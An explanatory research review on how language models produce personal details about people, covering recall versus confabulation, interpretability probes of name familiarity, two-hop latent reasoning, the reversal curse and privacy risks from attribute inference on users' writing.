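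Classifying the errors in this way requires someone who knows the person's life, and even then it is partly guesswork. The University of Bordeaux might be a guess at a plausible French university, or it might come from a page that mentions both Monperrus and a colleague there. Monperrus took one answer from each model, so his results don't show whether a model would have repeated the false affiliation in a differently worded answer.

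The error counts are also hard to compare between models. The longest biography was about eight times as long as the shortest, and a model that writes less has fewer chances to make errors. GPT-5-nano wrote the shortest answer and made no errors. A researcher with many publications leaves far more text on the web than most people do, though Monperrus considers himself representative of people who aren't widely known.

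### What other evidence could add

Audits of a model's answers "establish associations, not provenance", as Staufer and colleagues put it. For a single answer this is clearly right.

A set of answers can reveal somewhat more than a single answer. Suppose a model names Firm X as Ana's employer in nearly every wording of the question, but never names it for 100 other marine biologists with Portuguese names. If Firm X were a default answer or an inference from her name or field, it would turn up for the others too, and a model that was guessing would be unlikely to name the same small consultancy each time. That leaves recall, or a mix-up with someone who does work there. So comparisons can narrow down the origin of an answer if the control names carry the same cues. Tests that compare leaked contact details with details the model never saw use the same principle. LMP2 lacks such controls, and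 WikiMem's only such controls are misspelt names.

Telling recall from a mix-up takes evidence from outside the model. One source is the person concerned, who can say whether the claim is true and where it has appeared. For this reason, Staufer and colleagues asked participants whether each detail was online, but people don't remember everything that others have posted about them. Searching the training text is better, where that text is public. It could show whether any page says that Ana works for Firm X, or whether her name merely appears near the firm's. Researchers who train their own models can also leave out all the pages about a person. If the model still gives the same answer, the answer did not depend on those pages.

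Asking the model to label its own claims is a weaker option, because it keeps no log of where a detail came from and the label is itself a generated answer. In *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), models received three facts about a user, wrote a personalised response and then sorted their own claims into those stated in the facts, reasonable inferences, stereotypes and inventions. The paper's subtitle describes this self-monitoring as misleading.

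Even a well-designed test applies only to the system as it was when the researchers tested it. Many assistants now search the web before they answer, so the employer they name may come from a page they just found. Staufer and colleagues recommend that audit tools record the prompts, the model version, the time and the number of questions, and show how stable an answer is across wordings and against several baselines.

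Staufer and Morehouse point out that a claim can harm the person it names whether the model recalled it or made it up. They therefore base their legal proposals largely on how consistently a model repeats a claim.

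## Whether the model's internal state separates known people from unknown ones

Anyone who has a model's weights can record its activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model processes a text, and check whether names that appeared in the training text produce a different pattern from names that didn't. If they do, the difference might help separate recalled details from guesses.

### How researchers read activations

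The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that tries to tell familiar names from invented ones using the model's activations. Researchers train it on many names of each kind, then test it on new names. A good score shows that the activations contain information that separates the two groups, but not that the model uses it.

A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a very long list. Many features are active only for one kind of text, such as mentions of basketball, and researchers label them by looking at that text. Researchers can also strengthen or remove a feature to test whether it affects the model's answer.

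Tracing examines how a model produces a single answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a stand-in for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku out of 30 million features and mapped which features raised or lowered others as it reached an answer. They then tested the map by changing features in the original model. The method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

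### The route from a name to a fact

Suppose a model has stored Ana Example's employer and the text so far is "Ana Example works for". Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, summarise research that adds detail to Zucchet and colleagues' outline of recall:

1. Information about Ana gathers at the last token of her name, in the middle to late layers.
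2. Attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in a text, carries information about the relation ("works for") to the position just before the answer.
3. Attention brings in the value from several earlier positions, and "Firm X" becomes the likely next word.

The model adds up several contributions in the last step, so it can output a value because the name, the relation and other cues each raise its score a little.

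Inference and guessing seem to rely on different parts of the model than recall does. Saynova and colleagues found that the middle layers mattered most when a model recalled an exact fact, as earlier research had suggested. When the model guessed or relied on a cue such as a Swedish-sounding name, late layers at the last position played a critical role. This is some of the best evidence that recall is a distinct process. But a difference between groups of answers doesn't necessarily show how the model produced a single answer, and this one doesn't separate inference from guessing.

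Probe performance also varies by relation. Popovič and Färber had models fill in names that had been blanked out of a text, and trained probes to identify the relation just before the model wrote the second name. The probes chose among 16 relations, and their average score on a combined measure of precision and recall was 67% to 72%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 99% for "constellation" but 40% for "part of".

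The probes were less precise for relations with many possible values and for relations between entities that tend to be connected in other ways. One explanation, which Popovič and Färber suggest but did not test, is that the model represents several relations between the same pair in overlapping ways. That would make it easier for the model to wrongly present a fellow speaker, such as Rui Sample, as a co-author. The probes provide little evidence about storage because the text in the prompt already expressed the relation.

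For some relations, a simple linear formula approximates how a language model gets from a person to a value. Such a formula would return a value for any name, including an unfamiliar one. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested 15 relations on invented subjects and found that models were more likely to make up a value when the relation was closer to linear. The study does not directly show that the formula produces the made-up values.

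### Features that mark a name as familiar

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features in Google's Gemma 2 models that respond to familiarity itself. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted each one as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Across all four categories, some features were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones. The distinction was clearest in the middle layers, at the last token of the name. In one example, the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the feature for unknown names, although the model knew Michael Jordan. This is weak evidence that models process scrambled names, whose results Staufer's test subtracts, as unknown.

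The features also affected the models' behavior. Ferrando and colleagues tested the version of Gemma 2 2B trained as an assistant on 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made it decline almost every question, while removing that feature from the weights made it decline far fewer than usual. When they strengthened the known-name feature, it declined slightly fewer than usual and invented details about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown.

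The unknown-name feature also reduced attention to the name in later parts of the model. Less information about the person then reached the position where the model writes its answer. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group, and features for familiar people and topics suppress it. The model didn't recognise the name Michael Batkin and declined to say which sport he plays. When the researchers strengthened the familiar-name features, it named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

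The reverse experiments were less successful. Weakening the familiar-name features for Michael Jordan sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" instead of "Basketball", but strengthening the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model decline to answer. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. Both studies therefore show that these features can control whether a model answers, but the features probably capture only part of what normally decides it.

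If this account is roughly right, whether the model answers is partly separate from what it answers. A familiar name can then stop the model from refusing even when it has stored no information that answers the question.

### A famous paper credited to the wrong researcher

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku responded when asked to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a landmark paper he did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher on their own team, it declined to name one.

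For Karpathy, some of the familiar-name features from the Michael Jordan test were active, though more weakly. Strongly suppressing them made the model decline to answer. So the model probably answered because it recognised the name, not because it had stored a suitable title.

Lindsey and colleagues call the model's choice of paper a reasonable guess, since Karpathy is known for deep learning and the paper is one of the best known in that field. But they traced why the model failed to decline, not why it chose this title, and Karpathy has closer connections to the paper. He co-wrote a paper about the ImageNet competition that the landmark paper's system won, and he was a founding member of OpenAI alongside Ilya Sutskever, one of the landmark paper's real authors. Many web pages must mention these people and papers together.

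Asking the model about other famous deep learning researchers with no link to ImageNet would help to decide between these explanations. If it gave them the same false title, the title would reflect the field, but if it gave the title only for people linked to ImageNet, it would reflect a narrower link. Without this control, the false credit is good evidence that the model links Karpathy to deep learning, much as the false dissertation titles suggested for Adam Kalai, but weak evidence of anything narrower.

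### Predicting whether a name was in the training text

Ferrando and colleagues classified names as known or unknown from the model's answers, so a lucky guess can make an unknown name look known. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, classified names from the training text instead. They studied the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion weights and were trained on the Pile, a public text collection. For each real name in their questions, another language model invented substitute names with a similar background.

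They could not check every name, so they looked up samples of the names in the Pile. Depending on the kind of question, the median real name occurred 112 to 1,989 times and the median invented name 0 to 2 times. They then trained probes on the activations at the end of each name.

The usual score for such tests is the AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random example of one group above a random example of the other. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The probes scored above 0.9 on models with more than 2 billion weights. They did worst on questions about where people were born or died. Srinivas and colleagues suggest this is because the invented names in those questions appeared in the Pile more often than those in other questions. A plausible made-up name often belongs to a real person, so "unseen" is harder to define for people than for companies.

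The probes may also have picked up the style of the invented names, since one language model wrote them all and such models tend to reuse names. A name with over a hundred mentions is also much easier to distinguish from an unseen one than Ana's name, which appears on about a dozen pages.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested obscure people directly, using four Polish models. One part of the study asked about 42 famous athletes, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Instead of relying only on a probe, Brzezinka measured how concentrated a layer's activity is. If aᵢ is the activation of neuron i,

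pᵢ = aᵢ² ÷ (sum of all squared activations)

concentration = sum of all pᵢ²

If ten neurons are equally active and the rest are silent, the concentration is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. With a thousand equally active neurons, it is 0.001. The table gives the AUROC for this measure or a closely related one, whichever did better, and the number of famous athletes for whom all five of the model's answers were correct.

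| Model size (weights) | Famous vs obscure | Obscure vs invented | Famous athletes, all answers right (lenient marking) | Famous athletes, all answers right (strict marking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.99 | 0.70 | 6 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.99 | 0.74 | 16 of 42 | 2 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 1.00 | 0.82 | 24 of 42 | 10 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 0.97 | 0.81 | 33 of 42 | 19 of 42 |

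The model's activations separate famous from obscure athletes almost perfectly, but they separate obscure from invented ones much less well, and some of that difference may come from the spelling of the invented names. The scores are also slightly too high because Brzezinka reports the best layer. In a similar test on shuffled labels, picking the best layer gave 0.70 or more about one time in twenty. A trained probe separated obscure from invented names better, scoring 0.82 to 0.91. Brzezinka didn't check whether the obscure athletes were in the training text, so the test can't show how many mentions a name needs for the model to recognize it. Still, a model's activations for Ana would probably be closer to those for the invented people than to those for the famous ones.

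Even a clear signal of unfamiliarity doesn't stop a model from answering. The Polish models gave 2,520 answers about the athletes and declined only twice, though the prompt asked for a one-sentence answer. The Pythia models, which have no training as assistants, usually gave a specific false place for an invented person instead of a safely vague phrase such as "his hometown". The activations also stop being informative in some conditions, as the classifier results in Wang and colleagues' experiment with invented surnames showed.

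### When a better-known name takes over

A model may answer with someone more famous even when the prompt names a person or describes them exactly. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Elon Ganor, a photo artist and entrepreneur who has founded several technology companies. The prompt described Ganor, but the model gave a much higher probability to the false answer "Elon Musk".

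To see how this happened, Bhatia and colleagues translated the activations at each layer into the words they most resembled. By the last layer, the words for an entrepreneur and founder of technology companies clustered around "Musk". They attribute this to how often those descriptions appear with Musk in training text, but they didn't measure how often that happens, and the shared first name may have contributed. Their main tests also used small models, with a billion weights or fewer. The false answer reflects a real link between Musk and technology companies but contains no information about Ganor.

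Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, tested the effect of frequency directly. They invented 50 pairs of people who shared several facts, and trained three existing models further on texts about them. The texts repeated one shared fact more often for one person in each pair and another more often for the other person. The larger the imbalance, the more a question mentioning a fact pushed the model towards the person that fact had appeared with more often. This happened in all three models, but the largest shift was about nine times as great in Ministral-3 as in Llama-3.2.

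Tong and colleagues' example with real people is a question about which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with an act called All-Stars. The model chose Clapton, even though the second clue rules him out. The researchers suggest that the record label, which fits both men, has a stronger link to Clapton.

They also used questions about pairs of similar scientists from Hu and colleagues, who had suspected such associations but not measured them. Blanking out one attribute in the question, such as an award or university, considerably changed the model's preference between the two scientists. But the change was about as large for correct answers (0.50 on their scale) as for wrong ones (0.45), so a strong association is not itself a sign of error.

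Removing the most influential phrase often changed a wrong answer to the right one, while a right answer tended to become uncertain. A detector based on this difference reached an AUROC of 0.91 on questions where the model had separately been shown to have the relevant facts. The detector is useful for catching errors when a question offers two candidates, but an open question about Ana's co-authors doesn't offer a list of candidates.

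### Wrong answers that draw on the person's name

The most direct evidence on false details comes from Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*. They put 12,293 factual questions to Llama 3 8B, which answered 3,506 correctly. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated, meaning that it depended strongly on the name. There were 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 others.

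An example of an associated error is the false statement that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, where he lived and worked for years. (The paper's example of a correct answer, that he studied in Chicago, is also false. He taught law there. The slip shows how easily a strong association passes for a fact.)

Probes trained on the activations distinguished correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, but from associated errors with an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.69. Associated errors are false details that draw on the name, and their activations look much like those of recalled facts. These probes therefore mainly detect whether the model is drawing on something stored, and are poor at detecting whether the answer is true.

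This partly supports the stored-links view, and how strongly depends on how well known the person is. Among the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94% of answers were unassociated errors and only 1% were associated errors. Among the most viewed, the figures were 34% and 14%. So for someone like Ana, nearly all the wrong answers would have little to do with her name.

Training a model to decline could change which kinds of errors remain. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions that had produced unassociated errors. It then refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors and about 30% of those it had answered correctly. If these rates held for all the errors in the study, the associated share of the remaining errors would rise from 16% to about 43%. For the least viewed subjects, it would rise only from about 1%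 to 4%. A false detail from a model that often declines may therefore be more likely to reflect a real association, but mainly when the person is well known.

However, the "associated" label could include a nationality guessed from a surname, without any stored link to the person, because blocking the name also removes whatever the model infers from it. The cutoff is also somewhat arbitrary, because some correct answers presumably moved less than the average for correct answers.

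Suppose a researcher with access to the weights wanted to know why a model falsely named Rui Sample as Ana's co-author. A familiarity probe could suggest whether Ana's name was common in the training data, but a model can give a false co-author even for a familiar name, as Karpathy's case shows. If her name were unfamiliar, a stored link to Rui would be less likely but still possible. Blocking her name would show whether the answer depended on it, and repeating the test with similar Portuguese names would help to rule out the possibility that the model was responding only to the type of name. If the answer still depended on Ana in particular, the researcher would have decent evidence that the model links her to Rui, but not of what the link is.

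## Whether a model can state a true link that no document states

Suppose Ana Example's page at Firm X lists an earlier job at Laboratory Y, a research institute, from 2012 to 2015. Bruno Specimen's web page lists the same laboratory from 2013 to 2016. No page mentions the two together. When asked who Ana has worked with, a model answers "Bruno Specimen". The two did in fact work together on a project, which never led to a publication.

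A model may state a true link between two people that no document states, because the link follows from what it learned about each of them. The model has confabulated the link, since it had no record of it to store, but it didn't get it right by luck. If models can do this reliably, some details that look invented are worth a journalist checking, and some could expose ties that people had kept private. Then too, deleting every page that states a link wouldn't keep it out of the next model.

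To state a true collaboration that no document states, the model has to combine the two facts, and together they have to make a collaboration likely. Researchers have often tested whether models can combine facts, mostly with invented people or trivia, and the results depend on whether the facts are in the prompt or only in the weights.

### When the facts are in the prompt

Large models have little trouble inferring the link if a user pastes both web pages into the prompt. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, tested 11 open models with about 600 million to 70 billion weights. Each prompt stated two relations, such as that Beth is Alice's daughter and Carol is Beth's daughter, and included a question about a relation that followed from them, such as that Alice is Carol's grandmother. The 14 settings included family trees, age comparisons and networks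 of biological interactions. In most of them, models with more than about 10 billion weights reliably gave the implied relation without writing out any steps. They did just as well when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

To see how this works, the researchers also replaced the models' activations for "Beth" with those for "Eve" from another prompt, in which Eve's mother was Daisy. The models then answered as if Eve were Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. They had apparently represented the family relationships separately from the names. They also seemed to store each stated link on its own and to work out the grandmother only when asked for her.

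A model that can infer unstated links between random strings can do the same for people without any stored information about them. So if an assistant searches the web, finds Ana's page and Bruno's, and concludes that they overlapped, its answer is not evidence of what its weights contain.

Models make more errors on longer chains of relations. *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno, 2026) described six people who were each other's friends, enemies, parents or children. It then asked five models from 2024 and 2025 1,280 questions each, such as who the friend of Amber's parent is. Half of the questions asked for the person and half for a formula, such as friend(parent(amber)). The models got 95.0% of the formulas right but only 79.8% of the people. Across both kinds of question, average accuracy fell from 93.0%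 with two relations to 82.4% with five. GPT-4.1 dropped only from 98.1% to 92.8%, but Llama 3.3 dropped from 88.4% to 68.8%. The 32 human participants, who saw only questions with two relations, named the right person 82.8% of the time.

Small models do poorly even with two relations. In one test from *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the prompt gave three people's birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, then asked for a birth year. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Only the largest models, with 8 billion weights, reached about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. This roughly matches the threshold Qin and colleagues found.

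In all these tests, the answer follows logically from the facts, as it does when Alice must be Carol's grandmother. But sharing a laboratory, even for years, doesn't imply that two people ever worked together.

### Facts that work in one direction

A model may fail to reverse even a single fact that is stored only in its weights. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film. They wrote 30 paraphrases of each fact, always putting the name first for some facts and the description first for others.

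| Order in the training sentences | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the order was reversed, the model gave the right name no more probability than a random one. This did not happen when the fact was in the prompt.

Berglund and colleagues then asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 real celebrities, and it named a parent correctly 79% of the time. For each of the 1,573 pairs this produced, they gave it the parent's name and asked for the child. It succeeded only 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten tries counted as a success. They suspect that the training text seldom puts the parent first. GPT-4 may also have declined some questions to protect privacy, but Llama models without training as assistants showed the same kind of gap. Some of the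 parents must also share their names with other people, which would make the reverse question harder.

The gap between direct and reverse questions has shrunk since GPT-3 and GPT-4. In Calderon and colleagues' test on Wikipedia facts, it was 9 points for GPT-5. On multiple-choice questions, none of the 13 models they tested found reverse questions harder than direct ones. So a model can often pick out a reversed link that it fails to produce when it has no options to choose from.

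Using controlled training, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) traces the failure to word order, not to difficulty understanding inverse relations such as "parent" and "child". Training on both orders made accuracy nearly equal in the two directions. But Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found little evidence that models trained to answer in both directions store a single fact that they use in both. Their measurements fit better with two separate entries.

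To answer a question about Ana's colleagues, the model has to get from Laboratory Y to Bruno. Bruno's page mainly trains it in the opposite direction, because his name comes before the laboratory's. A staff list under the laboratory's own heading would help, because it puts the laboratory first. Naming both people in the question would also help, as in "Did Ana Example and Bruno Specimen ever work together?" But then the user must already suspect the link, and the study of invented meetings between historical figures found that models sometimes accept a link merely because the question assumes it.

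### Combining two stored facts

A two-hop question takes two facts in sequence to answer. For *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 pairs of facts. In one pair, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question is where Russ's spouse was born. The researchers fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on these facts, keeping the two facts in each pair in separate documents. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. The researchers tested the models on the other 243 pairs.

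All four models learned the separate facts. They did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out the steps, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

Llama did better than chance when both facts had appeared in the same training document, or when one was a real fact from its original training. In a test of the second case, Balesni and colleagues taught it that a fictional woman's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked for the release year of her favourite language. It got about 20% of such questions right. It could answer about 65% of direct questions about the real facts, so it would have scored roughly 65% if it had always combined the facts it had stored.

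Balesni and colleagues suspect that the sentence "Russ is married to Hay" teaches a model to produce "Hay" as an answer, but the two-hop question requires using Hay to look up another fact. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports this with experiments on small models trained from scratch. The lower layers correctly identified the person or thing in the middle, but the upper layers had mostly learned to turn a finished answer into output. They could use the middle item to look up a second fact only if that fact had appeared in two-hop questions during training. The failure went away when the researchers passed the information through the same layers twice.

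With real facts, it is hard to tell whether a model has combined separate facts. If a web page mentions both Ana and the city where her employer is based, a model may link the two without using the employer. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in the training text.

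In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) dealt with the problem by asking for combinations of facts that hardly anyone would write down, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. The models had to answer immediately, and the most common guess would be right less than 5% of the time. Some prompts ended with the numbers from 1 to 300, which contain no useful information but give the model more tokens to compute over.

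| Model | Two facts | Two facts, with the numbers | Three facts | Three facts, with the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, from 2023, got 9.7% of the two-fact questions right. No model did much better than chance on the four-fact questions. Gemini 3 Pro doesn't let users turn off its reasoning, so Greenblatt had to force it to answer immediately. He estimates a bit less than a 10% chance that this seriously inflated its scores.

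This is the best evidence so far that a model can combine facts in its weights into a true statement that no document contains. Models improved a lot between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro, and newer ones probably do better. But the questions use well-known facts about prizes, chemical elements and US states, and each step has one right answer. Ana's old job, however, appears on only one obscure page, and "someone who worked at Laboratory Y" fits many people.

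### One hidden fact behind thousands of clues

Evidence of a tie between two people could also consist of many weak clues, such as conference programmes that place them in neighbouring slots. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can piece together something that no single document reveals. They trained GPT-3.5 further on thousands of sentences, each giving the distance between a known city and a city identified only by a code, such as "City 50337" for Paris. Every known city was at least 2,000 km from the coded one, so that no single sentence revealed the answer.

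After training, the model named the right hidden city 56% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five. It could also use what it had inferred, for example to pick out a typical food of the city's country. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both. For clues like these, training on the documents worked better than putting them in the prompt. GPT-3.5 essentially failed when it was given up to 200 of the sentences in its prompt and couldn't write out any steps.

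The model was trained on 5,045 sentences about each hidden city and almost nothing else. Treutlein and colleagues point out that ordinary training text is far more mixed, which could make such inferences harder, though its variety might also help. About a dozen pages mention Ana, so a model would have to infer a fact about her from clues repeated several hundred times less often.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) comes closer to the laboratory example, because it is about inferring a likely explanation from facts learned in training. Its experiments used three invented chatbot personas. GPT-4o showed evidence of the right inference for one persona, and GPT-4o mini showed it for none.

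### What written reasoning changes

Many current assistants write out their reasoning before they answer. Once a model has written "Ana worked at Laboratory Y", that fact is in the text it is processing, and combining it with another fact becomes much like the family-tree task. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 96.8% of Greenblatt's questions correctly, and more than 95% of those that needed four facts.

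Reasoning also helps models recall single facts. In Calderon and colleagues' test, it cut GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why in *Thinking to Recall*, using short factual questions. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think", repeated to the same length, and accuracy on one set of questions still rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. So some of the benefit comes from extra computation alone.

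Most of the gain from reasoning came from its content. The model tended to list facts related to the question, which made the right answer easier to recall. When the researchers switched reasoning off and gave the model a short list of those facts, they recovered most of the gain.

But the model generates these facts itself, and some are false. Gekhman and colleagues checked every fact in the reasoning with a search-enabled model and found that answers were substantially more likely to be wrong when the reasoning contained a factual error. If a model wrongly writes that Ana worked at Laboratory Z, it may then name a real employee of Laboratory Z as her colleague, an answer that fits the reasoning but is false.

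A reader who can see the model's written reasoning can at least check Ana's laboratory and dates separately. Balesni and colleagues note that the written steps may not be how the model reached its answer, but wrong dates would undermine the conclusion either way.

### How often the inferred collaboration would be right

Suppose the model has the right laboratory and dates for both Ana and Bruno, and infers that they have published together. How often such an inference is right depends on what share of pairs of colleagues publish together. The rates below are assumptions, chosen to show how the calculation works.

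Say that each member of a laboratory has published with three of the others, on average. A laboratory of n people has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, of which 3n/2 have published together, so

P(right) = 3 ÷ (n − 1)

| People in the laboratory | Possible pairs | Pairs who have published together | Chance that the conclusion is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 9 | 60% |
| 16 | 120 | 24 | 20% |
| 40 | 780 | 60 | 7.7% |
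| 100 | 4,950 | 150 | 3.0% |

Suppose 1 in 1,000 pairs of marine biologists in the same country have published together, and sharing a laboratory of 16 people makes a joint paper 200 times as likely. Concluding that two members of such a laboratory have published together would still be wrong four times out of five. The conclusion is much more reliable for some pairs. If the head of the laboratory signs nearly every paper, naming the head as Ana's co-author will usually be right.

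Errors in the underlying facts lower the figures further. If the model gets each person's laboratory and dates right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets both people right 64% of the time. The 20% in the second row then falls to about 13%, ignoring answers that are right by chance.

These rates also cover pairs whose joint papers are in the training text, and the question here is about links that no document states. A published paper names its authors. If Ana and Bruno had written one, some page would probably list them both. Let p be the share of pairs who have published together and c the share of those pairs that the training text names together. Assume also that it never names the other pairs together. Then, for a pair that no page names together,

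P(published together) = p(1 − c) ÷ (1 − pc)

In the laboratory of 16, p is 20%. If c is 90%, then out of every 100 pairs, 2 have published together without appearing on any page, and 80 have not published together. The chance that Ana and Bruno have published together is therefore 2 in 82, or 2.4%. If c is 50%, the chance is 10 in 90, or 11%.

So the better the training text covers a group of people, the less likely an unstated link of this kind is to be real. The unstated links most likely to be true are those that leave little public trace, such as an abandoned project or a friendship. They are also the hardest to check, because a search would probably find nothing whether or not the link exists.

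### Ties between real people

No published study seems to have tested whether a model can name undocumented ties between real people from its weights alone. The experiments on two-hop questions and hidden facts used invented people, famous facts, cities or chatbots, and nearly all of the experiments had a single correct answer.

Calderon and colleagues' study comes closest to measuring this. It counts facts that a model failed to complete in their original context but got right in ordinary questions once it could reason. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and only about 5–20% of those they hadn't encoded. Some of that 5–20% may be real inferences from other facts, but some may be educated guesses or facts that the model had encoded and the test missed. All the facts came from Wikipedia, so none was undocumented.

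GPT-4o did poorly on questions about the relatives, partners and employers of ordinary EU residents, so there is little reason to expect models to be good at stating true links that no document states. But the test asked for one-word answers, with no room to reason, and GPT-4o is well behind current models.

A direct test could use pairs of scientists who once shared a laboratory but whose first joint paper appeared after the model's training text ends. Researchers would ask the model which of several former colleagues each scientist had collaborated with. The other options would be colleagues from the same laboratory and years, with similar publication records, who never wrote with that scientist. If the model chose the real partners more often than the others, it would be doing more than guessing from the shared workplace. Researchers would also have to search for earlier traces of the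 collaboration, such as a grant announcement or a conference abstract naming both people, since the model might have recalled the link from one of those.

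## How accurately models infer personal facts from what someone has written

A model given only a name must rely on its weights or a web search. But a user can also give it something a person wrote and ask what the text reveals about the writer. Suppose Ana Example posts on a diving forum under an anonymous username and mentions that she still converts prices into escudos in her head. Portugal switched to euro notes and coins in 2002, so the writer probably grew up there and is at least in their thirties. A model needs only general knowledge about Portugal to infer this, because the evidence about Ana is in her post.

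Inferring personal facts from someone's writing is called attribute inference, and it poses a different privacy problem from leaked training data. Privacy researchers described the danger in 2021, before anyone had measured it on a large scale. A model can correctly infer someone's religion, income or sexual orientation from patterns it learned from other people's data, and revealing the fact can harm the person as much as leaking a stored record would. Wrong inferences can also harm people if an employer or government agency relies on them. Deleting someone's data from the training text helps prevent leaks but does little to prevent inference, because the model doesn't need that data to infer facts about them.

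### The first large test

For *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues collected 5,814 comments that 520 Reddit users had written between 2012 and early 2016. The researchers read the comments and, where they could, labeled each user's age, sex, education, occupation, income, location, birthplace and relationship status. They kept the 1,066 labels they were at least "quite certain" about. They then had nine models guess the same eight attributes from the same comments.

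GPT-4, the best of the nine models, matched 85.5% of the researchers' labels with one guess and 95.2% with three. The researchers spent about 112 hours labelling, and they estimate that the models needed 240 times less time and 100 times less money. In one of their examples, a commenter complains about always getting stuck at an intersection while waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 answered Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre.

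The comments were old and public, so they could have been in the models' training data. Staab and colleagues checked for this and found that the models had memorized only a few common links and quotations. Inference therefore explains the results much better than recall does.

GPT-4's 85.5% accuracy, however, applies only to facts that a careful reader could already work out from the text. The 520 users had eight attributes each, which made 4,160 facts, and the researchers felt certain enough about only a quarter of them. They had also picked discussion groups where people were likely to reveal personal details. The researchers did not ask the users what was true, so the figure measures how often GPT-4 agreed with their reading of the same text.

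### What invented users can show

Staab and colleagues kept their data private to protect the users. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) introduced SynthPAI, a dataset other researchers could use, which has become the standard benchmark. GPT-4 invented 300 people, each with a writing style and values for the same eight attributes. Language models then played these people in 103 Reddit-like discussions and wrote 7,823 comments. The models were told to reflect each person's profile strongly without stating the attributes outright.

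The main advantage of invented profiles is that the correct answers are known. A human reader who inferred attributes from the comments matched the profiles 83% of the time, so the Reddit study's labels may also contain errors. If 17% of those labels were wrong, GPT-4's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 69%, if it shared all the researchers' mistakes, to about 98%, if nearly all its disagreements with them were their mistakes. The real range is probably narrower, since the Reddit study dropped the least certain labels.

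SynthPAI is also good for comparing models. Yukhymenko and colleagues tested 18, and the models that did well on real comments did well on the synthetic ones. Scores on the synthetic comments were about 10 points lower overall, with GPT-4 at 76%.

SynthPAI is a poor guide to how much strangers could learn about a real person from their comments. One of its invented taxi drivers remarks that people respected being driven around more once the driver had turned 30. Real taxi drivers often write about football or their children, and may leave no clue about their work. The clues in SynthPAI are also ones that a language model associates with taxi drivers, so another language model is well placed to recognise them. The dataset includes only labels that a human reader had inferred and that matched the profile, which left 1,110 of a possible 2,400 and removed the cases where someone's comments are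 misleading.

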